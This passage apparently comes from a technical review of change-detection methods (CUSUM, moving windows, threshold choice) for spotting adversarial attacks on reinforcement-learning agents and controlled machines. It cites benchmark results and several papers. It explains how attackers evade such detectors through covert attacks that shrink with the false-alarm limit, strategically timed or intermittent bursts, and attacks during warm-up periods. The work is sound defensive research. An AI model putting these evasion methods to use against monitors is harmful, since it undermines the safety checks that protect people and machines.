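It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The table shows six invented readings with h = 2 and an attack that begins at step 4.

| Step | Reading | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, clean | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2, clean | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3, clean | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4, attacked | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5, attacked | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
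| 6, attacked | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1, alarm |

No single reading is enough to reach the threshold, and the reading at step 5 counts as evidence against an attack, so the alarm comes on the third attacked reading.

Holding the sum at zero or above prevents a long clean period from delaying the alarm. Clean readings lower the sum by 0.5 per step on average, so without this limit it would be about −500 after 1,000 clean steps. An attack that raises it by 0.5 per step would then need about 1,000 steps just to bring it back to zero.

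*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) cites a classical proof that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case mean delay than CUSUM. If CUSUM is slow to detect an attack under the conditions of that proof, another rule can't shorten the worst-case delay without more false alarms or more informative observations.

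### The delay formula

How fast the sum rises under attack depends on how much the attacked readings differ from clean ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this difference. It is the average log-likelihood ratio over attacked readings,

D = E[log(q₁(x) / q₀(x))], with x drawn from q₁,

and it equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. After the attack begins, the sum rises by about D per step. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection*, note that for a high threshold the delay is therefore very likely to be close to h/D.

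The threshold also determines the average run length to a false alarm, γ. On clean readings the sum tends to fall, so it can reach h only through an unusual series of high readings. Each increase in h makes such a series rarer by a constant factor, so γ grows roughly exponentially with h, and h is roughly log γ. Substituting this into h/D gives the first-order result:

mean delay ≈ log γ / D.

When an attack shifts the mean of a normal distribution by μ standard deviations, D = μ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation has D = 0.5. With a run length γ of 100,000 steps, log γ is 11.5, and the mean delay is about 11.5/0.5 = 23 steps.

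Ramtin and colleagues also give a more accurate approximation and prove that it becomes exact when the attacked distribution approaches the clean one as γ grows. For the normal shift, the threshold h solves e^h − h − 1 = γD, and the delay is (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / D. The table compares the two calculations.

| Shift, in standard deviations | First-order delay, γ = 100,000 | Finer estimate | First-order delay, γ = 1,000 | Finer estimate |
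| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 67 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 2,303 | 1,046 | 1,382 | 243 |

An attacker who halves the shift makes the first-order delay four times as long. The designer can change the delay much less by adjusting the threshold. For a shift of half a standard deviation, lowering the threshold enough to cut the average run between false alarms from 100,000 to 1,000 steps reduces the delay from 92 steps to 55. At 20 steps a second, this detects each attack less than two seconds sooner, but false alarms go from one every 83 minutes on average to one every 50 seconds.

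The first-order formula is inaccurate for weak attacks and short run lengths. For a shift of 0.1 and a run length of 1,000, it gives a delay of 1,382 steps, which is longer than the average time to a false alarm. Even with a run length of 100,000, its result of 2,300 steps is more than twice the finer estimate, so that figure is only a rough guide.

More sensors can greatly shorten the delay, because divergences add up across independent readings. If an attacker shifts 100 independent readings by 0.1 standard deviations each, the total divergence is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The first-order delay falls from 2,303 steps to 23, the same as for a single reading shifted by a full standard deviation. A camera supplies far more than 100 pixel values, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The calculation also assumes that the direction of each shift is known.

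### Choosing a threshold and raising the divergence

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, express the trade-off between delay and false alarms as a loss. Over T steps, the defender loses

C · FPR · T + (damage per step, added up from onset to alarm),

where C is the cost of investigating a false alarm. Consider one attack in 100,000 steps that shifts readings by half a standard deviation. With an average run length of 1,000 steps, the defender investigates about 100 false alarms and suffers 55 steps of damage. With a run length of 100,000, there is about one false alarm and 92 steps of damage. The lower threshold saves 37 attacked steps at the cost of 99 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one attacked step does more harm than about 2.7 false alarms.

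In one model, the damage an attack does per step changes over time, and the attacker knows the threshold and starts when the total damage before detection will be greatest. The proposed remedy is to lower the threshold during critical periods and raise it at other times. In simulations of a water distribution network, this reduced the defender's loss compared with the best fixed threshold. The designer of a robot arm could likewise lower the threshold while the arm is near a person. Varying the threshold this way requires knowing in advance when an attack would be most harmful.

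A designer can also shorten the delay by making attacked data differ more from clean data. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces a machine's sensor readings with fake ones that have similar statistics. The controller adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. Genuine readings reflect the machine's response to the watermark, but the fake ones don't. A CUSUM test that uses both the watermark and the readings can therefore have a larger divergence between attacked and clean data to detect.

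Watermarking makes control slightly worse, even when there is no attack. The detector also needs the watermark as well as the observations, and the method fails if the attacker can read the controller's commands. Naha and colleagues accept these drawbacks because a late alarm can be useless. In one of their simulated systems, the machine became unstable soon after the fake readings began.

### When the assumptions fail

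The delay formula assumes that observations are independent, that the designer knows the distributions of clean and attacked observations, that the attack continues until the alarm, and that the run length is long. Real attacks on agents can violate each of these assumptions.

The distribution of attacked observations, q₁, is usually the hardest to know. Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues point out in *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* (2018) that an attacker may combine several attacks or invent a new one, so the designer often can't specify q₁ in advance. A generalized CUSUM test can estimate an attack's size from the data, but only if the designer knows the attack's form.

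A wrong guess about the attack can cause long delays. Cooper and Meyn analyse tests that add up some quantity other than the true log-likelihood ratio. For a high threshold h, the delay is close to h divided by the average amount that the attacked readings add per step. The detector in the earlier example expects a shift of 1 and adds x − 0.5 at each step. With a threshold of 11.5, its delay depends on the real shift as follows.

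| Real shift | Average change in the sum per step | Delay with the wrong guess | Delay with the right guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.5 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | 46 | 41 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 115 | 64 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | no steady rise | 144 |

When the real shift is below 0.5, the sum tends to fall even during the attack, so the alarm sounds only after a chance run of high readings. A detector built to catch strong attacks quickly can therefore be slow to detect weak ones.

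Kurt and colleagues train a detector with reinforcement learning, so they don't have to specify the attack distribution. At each step, the detector either raises an alarm or waits for another measurement. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and c for each step of waiting during an attack. They train it on weak simulated attacks to make it sensitive to small deviations. They argue that an attacker can then avoid detection only with attacks too weak to do much damage.

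Attacks that pause can also delay an alarm, because clean readings between attacked ones bring the detector's running sum back down. An agent's consecutive observations are also strongly correlated, and their distribution changes over an episode even without an attack. For example, a robot arm reaching for a cup produces different readings at the start and end of the movement. A test that treats each reading as an independent draw from one clean distribution can mistake this normal change for an attack.

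### An adversary who adapts to the false-alarm limit

The delay formula holds for a fixed attack, with γ chosen by the designer. Ramtin and colleagues consider an attacker who knows γ and weakens the attack accordingly. They call the attacker covert if the mean delay grows in proportion to γ. The alarm for a real attack then takes as long to arrive as a false alarm would, up to a constant factor.

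The outcome depends on the product γD. If the attack stays fixed, γD grows with the run length γ, and the delay increases only logarithmically. For a shift of half a standard deviation, each tenfold increase in γ adds about 18 steps. The attacker can instead keep γD constant or let it shrink, which for a normal distribution requires the shift to shrink at least as fast as 1/√γ.

With a run length γ of 100,000 steps, a shift of 1/√γ is 0.0032 standard deviations. For this shift, the formulas of Ramtin and colleagues give a mean detection delay of about 56,000 steps, compared with 100,000 steps to a false alarm. The delay grows in proportion to the run length if the attacker adjusts the shift, so a designer who raises the threshold to make false alarms ten times rarer also makes the delay ten times as long.

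Ramtin and colleagues find that a shift this small can do more total damage than a larger one if the damage accumulates, whereas Kurt and colleagues argue that weak attacks in general are harmless. Ramtin and colleagues multiply the shift by the number of steps before the alarm to get the total. For γ = 100,000, a shift of 1 gives a total of about 20, a shift of 0.1 gives 105, and a shift of 0.0032 gives 178. Shifts much smaller than 0.0032 do less total damage. A shift of 0.001, for example, can't do more than 100 in total damage, because the mean delay can't be longer than the run length. The greatest total damage grows in proportion to √γ.

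An attacker can benefit from the total of many small changes, for example by diverting a little money or sending a little extra network traffic at each step. Altering an agent's observations, however, helps an attacker only if the agent's actions change, and a shift of 0.0032 standard deviations would seldom change one. For agents, the result is therefore best read as a limit on what a detector can guarantee. It also applies to large γ and to a steady change in independent readings, and Ramtin and colleagues work it out in detail only for normal and exponential distributions.

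### Delays measured on a lunar lander

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues measured how long eight detectors took to respond to faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that lands by firing its engines. Each observation has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rotation speed, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. The same trained policy flew the lander in every episode.

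Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 clean episodes, then tested them on nine faults, with 20 episodes for each. Each episode had 500 steps, and every fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps for an alarm. If no alarm came, they recorded a delay of 334 steps. The table shows averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | What its score measures | AUROC | Delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
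| Probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) | Smallest error among many sampled predictions of the next observation | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics, such as averages and trends, in a sliding window | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the observation in clean data | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among the predictions of several networks | 0.720 | 131.6 |
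| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the clean average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which similar sequences move apart | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated excess over a clean average | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM, which also uses the agent's actions, had the highest AUROC and the longest delay. The delay was long because PEDM set its threshold at the highest score from the clean data held out for calibration, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores. One unusually bad prediction in the calibration data is enough to raise the threshold above the scores of faulty steps. For example, if clean scores lie between 1 and 2 except for a single 9, and faulty steps score between 3 and 5, the AUROC is almost perfect but no faulty step reaches the threshold of 9.

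The differences in delay therefore reflect the threshold rules as well as the detectors. With a percentile threshold, PEDM would respond sooner and raise more false alarms, but Mittag and colleagues don't report by how much. Their results do show that a high AUROC is a poor guide to when an alarm will come.

The proof that CUSUM is optimal doesn't apply to this benchmark, so CUSUM's poor result doesn't contradict it. The benchmark's version adds up how far a chosen quantity exceeds its clean average plus a margin, instead of using the true log-likelihood ratio. The lander's observations are also neither independent nor drawn from one fixed distribution.

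### Which faults were hard to detect

Five of the nine faults altered recorded observations after the flight. They added noise, set random readings to zero, shuffled some readings across time, moved the readings to a new average with a wider spread (a regime switch), or replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The other four acted during the flight. A stuck actuator repeated an old engine command, and the other three faults exaggerated the lander's movements. One did so at every step, one only when the policy fired the main engine, and one by an amount that grew over 200 steps.

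| Fault | Highest AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest mean delay of any detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled readings | 0.999 (time-series features) | 0.0 | 0.0 (time-series features) |
| Noise | 0.999 (time-series features) | 0.1 | 0.1 (time-series features) |
| Readings set to zero | 0.998 (time-series features) | 0.9 | 0.9 (time-series features) |
| Regime switch | 0.997 (kernel density) | 0.0 | 0.0 (Mahalanobis distance) |
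| Exaggerated movement | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297.3 | 26.9 (time-series features) |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 (kernel density) | 45.3 | 32.1 (Mahalanobis distance) |
| Growing exaggeration | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326.1 | 81.3 (time-series features) |
| Old observations | 0.697 (PEDM) | 322.8 | 72.6 (time-series features) |
| Exaggeration with main engine only | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334.0 | 145.9 (CUSUM) |

The first four faults make the observations look abnormal immediately, and the best detectors responded within a step. The faults that changed the lander's motion took much longer to detect. For exaggerated movement, PEDM had an AUROC 0.028 higher than time-series features but raised the alarm about 270 steps later.

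Old observations are hard to detect because each was normal when the sensor recorded it, and only its relation to the surrounding observations and actions is wrong. Exaggeration with the main engine only is hard to detect because the fault is intermittent, so many steps after onset are unaffected. PEDM's mean delay of 334.0 for this fault means it almost never raised an alarm.

The strength of a fault also matters, as the delay formula would suggest. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM on movements exaggerated by different amounts. The AUROC was 0.608 when each movement was 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when it was 120% larger. To catch 95% of faulty steps, PEDM would have had to flag 69.5% of clean steps in the weaker case and 17.0% in the stronger one.

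The kernel-density detector responds to the stuck actuator once the wrong thrust has pushed the lander into an unusual state. It doesn't compare the engine command with what the engine did, so the mean delay of 45 steps includes the time the fault took to visibly disturb the flight. An alarm of this kind may come only after damage has begun.

### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector can appear to recognise a fault when its score simply rises during every episode. Mittag and colleagues compared the Lyapunov detector's scores before and after step 166 and found an AUROC of 0.901. When they repeated the comparison on clean episodes, labelling the steps after 166 as faulty although no fault had occurred, the AUROC was still 0.812. The score is higher late in the flight with or without a fault, so most of the apparent success came from the passage of time.

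To remove this effect, Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty episode with a clean episode that had the same random seed, using only the steps after 166 in both. A score that merely rises with time rises in both episodes, so the rise doesn't help separate them. In this comparison, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. All the AUROC values in the two tables above come from this comparison.

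The clean-run check also showed drift in most of the other detectors. Five of them, including PEDM and CUSUM, had values between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 would mean no drift. The kernel-density detector had a value of 0.376, so its score tended to fall during a clean flight. Comparing scores before and after onset would have made that detector look worse than it is.

Matching clean and faulty flights by time doesn't remove every difference between them. A fault during the flight changes the lander's path, so at step 300 the clean lander may be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air. The detector may then be responding to the phase of the flight rather than the fault itself. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these effects because a real detector would encounter them too.

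The benchmark counts any alarm after step 166 as a detection, even one that would have come without the fault, so false alarms can affect the measured delays. A detector that flagged 1% of steps at random would have a mean delay of about 96 steps under this rule. For old observations, the detector with time-series features had a shorter mean delay of 72.6 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533, so many of its alarms may have been false alarms that happened to follow the fault. The same applies to CUSUM's mean delay of 145.9 steps for exaggeration with the main engine, where its AUROC was 0.470. The share of clean steps that each detector flags at its own threshold would settle the question, but the published tables don't include it.

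All these results come from one policy in one environment with eight numbers per observation. They also concern faults, which aren't designed to avoid detection. The short delays for noise and missing readings therefore don't show that a detector would respond as quickly to an optimized attack. The long delays are more informative because they occurred even though nobody was trying to delay detection.

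### Missing alarms and deadlines

An average delay is hard to interpret when some attacks never cause an alarm. For example, detector A might respond after 10 steps in half of the episodes and never in the rest, while detector B always responds after 172 steps. If the tester leaves out the episodes without an alarm, A has a mean delay of 10 steps and looks excellent. If the tester records 334 steps for those episodes, as Mittag and colleagues do, both detectors have a mean delay of 172 steps.

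Recording the maximum delay for missed attacks is fairer, because leaving them out improves the score of a detector that misses the difficult ones. But the mean then depends on the length of the episode. With 1,000 more steps per episode, A's mean would rise to 672 with no change in its behaviour. A tester can avoid this by reporting the share of attacks that the detector catches within 10, 50 and 200 steps. A catches 50% within each limit, while B catches none within 10 or 50 steps and all of them within 200.

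Measuring detection delay also requires a rule for alarms raised before the attack begins. If a detector is already raising an alarm when the attack begins, a tester who looks only at later steps will record a delay of zero. The usual measure penalizes every early alarm equally. Cooper and Meyn instead base the penalty on how many steps early the alarm comes, because some systems show signs that a change is about to happen, and an alarm shortly beforehand can be useful. This makes sense for a machine that is wearing out, but when an attacker chooses the moment, the observations before the attack may contain no such signs, and an alarm just before it is probably a coincidence.

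Which of these delays is acceptable depends on how soon the attack causes harm. Suppose an altered camera image would make a robot arm hit an obstacle one second after the attack begins, or 20 steps at 20 steps a second. If the arm needs four steps to stop and the detector needs one to compute its score, 15 steps remain for gathering evidence. If the detector needs a 16th step of evidence, its alarm may help someone investigate the collision but comes too late to prevent it, so the attack counts as missed for the purpose of protecting the arm.

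The delay formula gives the weakest attack that such a detector can catch in time on average. With a run length of 100,000 steps, a mean delay of 15 steps requires a divergence of 11.5/15 ≈ 0.77, or a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations in a single reading. Even at this strength, many alarms would miss the 15-step deadline because the delay varies from one attack to the next.

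## Attacks that are brief, intermittent or start at unexpected times

The delay formula assumes that an attack continues until the alarm. An attacker who stops sooner may never trigger the alarm, and a short attack can often still succeed because some steps of an episode matter far more than others. In the Atari game Pong, the agent's paddle movements make no difference while the ball is far away, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive.

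Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a strategically-timed attack, which alters an observation only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. In their Pong example, altering the observation at step 84 made the agent miss the ball, while altering it at step 25 didn't affect the reward. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much, on average, as attacking all of them. They argued that attacking fewer steps would also help the attacker avoid detection, but they didn't test this against a detector.

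A detector can miss a brief, intermittent or unexpectedly timed attack if it raises no alarms during a warm-up period, uses too long a window, keeps a running sum that falls back between bursts, or was trained on attacks that always start at the same step.

### No alarms during the warm-up

Some detectors need to observe many steps before their scores are useful. For example, AD³, the action-monitoring detector from *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, estimates how likely each action is to follow another in the current episode, then compares these probabilities with those from clean episodes. After only a few actions, the estimate is so rough that every episode looks abnormal. Tekgul and colleagues therefore made AD³ skip the first 400 steps in Pong and the first 60 in Breakout. It then judges the scores over a window of 200 steps in Pong and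 40 in Breakout.

In Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks against all three agents with no misses or false alarms, in tests of ten episodes each. If it needs its whole window, its first alarm comes around step 600, or about 40 seconds into the game. In one experiment, the agent could suspend the game and avoid a loss if the alarm came at any time before the end, so a late alarm worked as well as an early one, which would not be true for a robot that could hit something before the alarm.

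The results were weaker in the other two games. Attacked episodes of Breakout could end after as few as 112 steps, 12 steps after AD³ completes its first window. In the worst combination of agent and attack, both precision and the true positive rate were 0.2. In Freeway, AD³ was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations and caught 50% to 80% of attacked episodes in the other three. Tekgul and colleagues attribute these misses to attacks that changed few of the agent's actions, in some episodes only 20 to 30%.

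AD³ is designed for attacks that continue throughout an episode, and its designers acknowledge that an attacker could avoid it by attacking less often. An attack confined to the first 400 steps of Pong can't cause an alarm while it is under way. It might cause one later, because AD³'s estimate of the action distribution still includes the altered actions, but each further clean action reduces their effect on the estimate.

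Statistical tests can have the same gap. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, point out that earlier versions of two moving-window tests couldn't raise an alarm until the first window was full. Researchers studying those versions counted only changes that began after that point, so their results don't reflect misses during the warm-up. Sokolov and colleagues instead let both tests raise alarms from the first step, and they adjust one test's threshold while the window fills. That test's false alarm rate then peaks early in the run.

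### Windows that average an attack away

Averaging scores over a window suppresses random noise, but it also dilutes a brief attack. Suppose that clean scores are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack raises k of the w scores in a window by μ. The window's average rises by kμ/w, while its random variation has a standard deviation of 1/√w. Measured in those standard deviations, the rise is

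kμ / √w.

Five attacked steps with a shift of 1 therefore raise the average of a five-step window by 2.2 standard deviations, but the average of a 100-step window by only 0.5. The table gives the chance that a single window exceeds a threshold of three standard deviations when it contains as much of the attack as possible.

| Attack | Window of 5 steps | Window of 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps, shift of 1 | 22% | 0.6% |
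| 100 steps, shift of 0.3 | 1% | 50% |

The long window almost always misses the brief attack, and the short one is poor at detecting the weak, lasting attack, even though it is applied many times during that attack. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that a moving-window test appears sensitive to a mismatch between its window length and the duration of the change.

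Sokolov and colleagues tested different window lengths on changes lasting 5 to 10 steps. A test that adds up the evidence over a fixed window worked better with a window of 5 than 10, so they recommend matching the window to the shortest change expected. A CUSUM restricted to recent observations worked better with the longer window. It uses the strongest run of evidence within the window, so clean steps before a brief attack don't dilute the evidence of the attack. However, an attacker may choose a shorter duration than the designer expected.

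### Sums that fall back between bursts

CUSUM needs no fixed window, but its running sum falls on clean readings, so a pause in the attack erases evidence. Suppose that an attack raises the mean of a normal reading by μ standard deviations, and that the designer has guessed μ correctly. Each attacked reading then adds μ²/2 to the sum on average, and each clean reading subtracts the same amount. If the attacker alters a fraction p of the steps, the average change per step is

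p · μ²/2 − (1 − p) · μ²/2 = (μ²/2)(2p − 1).

The result is positive only if p is greater than one half, so when the attacker alters fewer than half the steps, the evidence doesn't build up on average, however large the shift. The next table shows the effect for μ = 1 and a threshold of 11.5. The delays come from a standard approximation and assume that the attacked steps are scattered at random.

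| Share of steps attacked | Average change in the sum per step | Approximate mean delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +0.50 | 23 |
| 75% | +0.25 | 42 |
| 50% | 0 | 130 |
| 25% | −0.25 | 2,000 |

Even when the average change is zero or negative, a chance run of high readings eventually reaches the threshold, so the attack can still be detected. Attacking a quarter of the steps was enough in the Atari games, but such an attack takes nearly 90 times as long to detect as a continuous one. Most of those games would be over or decided by then.

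Real attacks are more likely to come in bursts than at random steps. A burst of 10 attacked steps raises the sum by 5 on average, less than half of what an alarm requires, and 20 clean steps afterwards are more than enough to bring it back to zero. Each burst has a few per cent chance of reaching the threshold through unusually high readings, so an alarm typically takes dozens of bursts. A burst of 30 steps would usually cause an alarm before it ended.

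A designer who expects intermittent attacks can build that expectation into the test. If each step has a 25% chance of being attacked, the correct log-likelihood ratio for a reading x is

log(0.75 + 0.25 · e^(x − 0.5)).

A clean reading can lower this value by at most 0.29, so pauses in the attack erase much less evidence. The sum now rises by about 0.04 per step during the attack, which cuts the first-order delay from 2,000 steps to about 290. However, a continuous attack takes about 45 steps to detect instead of 23. The calculation also requires a good guess of the size of the shift and the share of steps attacked.

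Detectors that compare each observation's score with the threshold separately don't have this problem, because they don't keep a running sum that can fall back. Xiong and colleagues' detector works this way and missed few attacked steps, even though the attacker acted only at chosen moments. However, it needs a clear signal at each attacked step.

### Attacks that always start at the same step

Training or tuning can make a detector rely on attacks starting at a particular time. Suppose every training episode has 500 steps and every attack runs from step 166 to the end. A detector with a memory could label every one of those steps correctly by counting to 166 and raising an alarm, without learning anything about attacks. It would miss an attack from step 20 to step 60 and flag every clean episode from step 166 onwards.

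A detector tuned on attacks that start late can miss attacks that start early. Suppose a detector's clean score rises steadily from 0 to 5 over 500 steps, and an attack adds 2 to it. If the designer tunes the threshold on attacks that begin at step 350, a value of 5.2 separates attacked from clean steps perfectly. But an attack that begins at step 100 scores only 3 at first and doesn't cross the threshold until after step 320. If it ends before then, the detector misses it.

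The evidence for this weakness is indirect. Every fault in the lunar-lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues starts at the same step, and several detectors' scores drifted during clean flights, so with a fixed threshold, early and late faults are not equally easy to detect. The benchmark doesn't measure how much worse those detectors would do with other starting times.

One remedy is to vary when attacks start during training and tuning. Another is to set a separate threshold for each phase of the task, using clean scores from that phase. Each threshold is then less certain because it is based on less calibration data, and the detector needs a reliable way to tell which phase the agent is in. If the phase is inferred from the observations, an attacker may be able to alter the inferred phase as well.

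### Tests for short attacks and their price in false alarms

The simplest protection against both short and long attacks is to run a short window and a long one in parallel and raise an alarm when either exceeds its threshold. Two windows have up to twice the false positive rate of one. In the earlier example, raising both thresholds from 3 to 3.2 standard deviations halves each window's false positive rate, which brings the total back to that of one window. The short window's chance of catching the five-step attack falls from 22% to 17%, and the long window's chance of catching the 100-step attack falls from 50% to 42%. These losses are modest given that the detector now covers both kinds of attack, although the brief attack still usually goes undetected.

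Statisticians have also developed tests for transient changes, which end after a limited time. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), on satellite navigation, aims to minimize the probability of missing a detection deadline at an acceptable false alarm rate, rather than the average delay. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) similarly compares tests by their power to detect a signal at a given probability of false detection.

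Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, derived the best test for one version of this problem. An alarm counts as a success if it comes within a fixed number of steps after a change begins, and the average run length to a false alarm must not fall below a given value. Their test combines the evidence for every starting time within that last stretch of steps and ignores anything older. For two steps, if ℓₜ is the likelihood ratio of the current reading and ℓₜ₋₁ that of the previous one, the combined evidence is

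ℓₜ(1 + ℓₜ₋₁) = ℓₜ + ℓₜ · ℓₜ₋₁.

The first term covers a change that began at the current step, and the second covers a change that began one step earlier. The threshold depends on the current reading, because strong evidence now may be more useful when combined with the next reading.

For a shift of one standard deviation and an average of about 100 clean steps between false alarms, the new test raised an alarm within two steps 19.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the Shewhart test, which judges each reading on its own, and 9.9% for CUSUM. These figures are for the least favourable of five starting times. With a false alarm every 20 steps, all three tests succeeded between 43% and 46% of the time. A better test helps, but even the new one missed about four out of five changes with a false alarm every 100 steps, a rate few operators would tolerate.

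Tajer and Heydari also describe a case in which CUSUM can't respond in time. If a change leaves the mean alone but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, no single reading can have a likelihood ratio above 5. Starting from zero, the running sum can then rise by at most 2 · log 5 ≈ 3.2 in two steps, so a threshold above 3.2 makes an alarm within the deadline impossible. An attacker who feeds an agent unnaturally smooth sensor readings would cause this kind of change.

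Sokolov and colleagues measured how the false alarm limit affects the detection of slightly longer changes, which last 5 to 10 steps and shift by one standard deviation. The table shows the share of changes detected before they ended, for the least favourable starting time. The run lengths are calculated from the false alarm probabilities.

| Chance of a false alarm in ten clean steps | Average run length to a false alarm | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving sum with adjusted early thresholds |
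| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95 | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 3% | 6% | 6% |

At the strictest setting, the specialised tests detect about twice as many changes as CUSUM, but still only 6%. The false alarm limit affects the detection rate far more than the choice of test. Allowing a false alarm every 1,000 steps instead of every 10,000 raises the detection rate from 13% to about 40%. Changes lasting 7 to 15 steps are easier to detect, but all the tests still miss more than 80% of them at the same 0.01% setting, now measured over 15 clean steps.

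A detector that watches for longer also needs a higher threshold. For a CUSUM test that looks for a transient change in n observations, *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) gives a simple bound on the probability of any false alarm:

P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1) · e^(−h).

A threshold h of 10.8 is enough to keep the probability of a false alarm below 1% over 500 steps, and a threshold of 16.1 is enough over 100,000 steps. A continuous attack with a shift of one standard deviation must last about 22 steps to reach the first threshold and about 32 to reach the second. These thresholds come from a cautious bound, so lower ones may suffice.

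At a run length of 100,000 steps, the delay formula requires a shift of about 3.4 standard deviations in a single reading to detect an attack that lasts two steps. The formula and all the figures in this discussion assume independent readings with known distributions.

### How soon an attack can do its damage

A detector that needs 20 steps to detect an attack is adequate if the attack takes 200 steps to cause harm. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much signal loss was enough to crash three simulated machines: a pendulum balanced upright, a cart balancing a pole, and a small drone moving in a vertical plane. During the loss, no new commands reached the motors, which kept repeating the last one. A standard feedback controller ran each machine at 20 or 25 steps a second.

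| Machine | Average signal loss before a crash | In seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 22.7 steps | 1.14 |
| Cart and pole | 21.9 steps | 0.88 |
| Drone | 18.9 steps | 0.76 |

For comparison, a well-tuned CUSUM test that averages 100,000 steps between false alarms takes an average of 20 to 23 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and 67 to 92 steps to detect a shift half that size. On the lunar lander, the detectors' average delays ranged from 49 to 272 steps, so many alarms would come after the crash. The signal loss also began at or near the first step, so a detector with a 25-step warm-up would often miss the whole event.

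An attack of average length is not guaranteed to succeed. When the signal was lost continuously from the first step, it took 30 steps to crash the pendulum or the cart in at least 95% of runs, and 80 steps crashed the drone in only 91%. Fewer steps could be enough against controllers that send commands less often. With one such controller, the cart's pole fell after an average of about ten steps of signal loss. In one run, the attacker first waited about a quarter of a second for the pole to drift.

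Signal loss cuts the controller off from the motors completely, whereas a small perturbation to an observation may change an action only slightly or not at all. All three machines are also unstable and fall quickly without control. An attack restricted to small changes in the observations would probably take longer to cause a failure, and a parked car or a slow robot arm would leave more time to detect the attack.

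Detecting signal loss also differs from detecting adversarial perturbations. The sensor readings remain genuine, so an observation-only detector can respond only to the machine's abnormal motion, while a simple check for missing commands could reveal the loss almost immediately. The study therefore shows how little time some machines have to spare, but provides little evidence of how well detectors would perform against small perturbations.

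### Whether fewer attacked steps do less damage

Tekgul and colleagues defend AD³ by arguing that an attacker who pauses to avoid detection does less damage, but they did not measure this trade-off. Simulations by Haroon and colleagues give the argument some support. Under the standard controller, regular bursts of signal loss separated by pauses never crashed the cart and crashed the pendulum in only 3% of runs, because the controller recovered during the pauses. The same bursts did crash the drone, but this took about 50 steps of signal loss on average instead of 19.

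Haroon and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. In a simplified linear model of the machine, each step of signal loss can multiply its deviation from balance by up to a fixed factor, and each period of normal control shrinks the deviation. For a given number of lost steps, their upper limit on the final deviation is therefore highest when the steps are lost in one block. For machines like these, an attack that pauses often enough for the CUSUM score to fall back to zero may also give the controller time to undo the attack's effects.

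A brief attack can do serious damage when a few decisions settle the outcome and the agent can't reverse them. A balancing controller can correct a small tilt at the next step, but an agent that has missed the ball in Pong can't win back the point. On average, the strategically-timed attack did as much damage by targeting a quarter of the steps as it would have by targeting all of them, because attacking the other steps added little. A robot arm that moves freely for most of a task and then passes close to a person is similarly vulnerable.

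Attacking fewer steps can do more damage. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) constructed a small grid world in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a square and the next move. An attacker who pushes the agent away from its preferred action at every step also disrupts that shared move, which makes the worst outcome less likely, so the attacker does more damage by leaving the agent alone at that square. One constructed example proves only that such cases exist, but that is enough to rule out using the number of attacked steps as a measure of damage.

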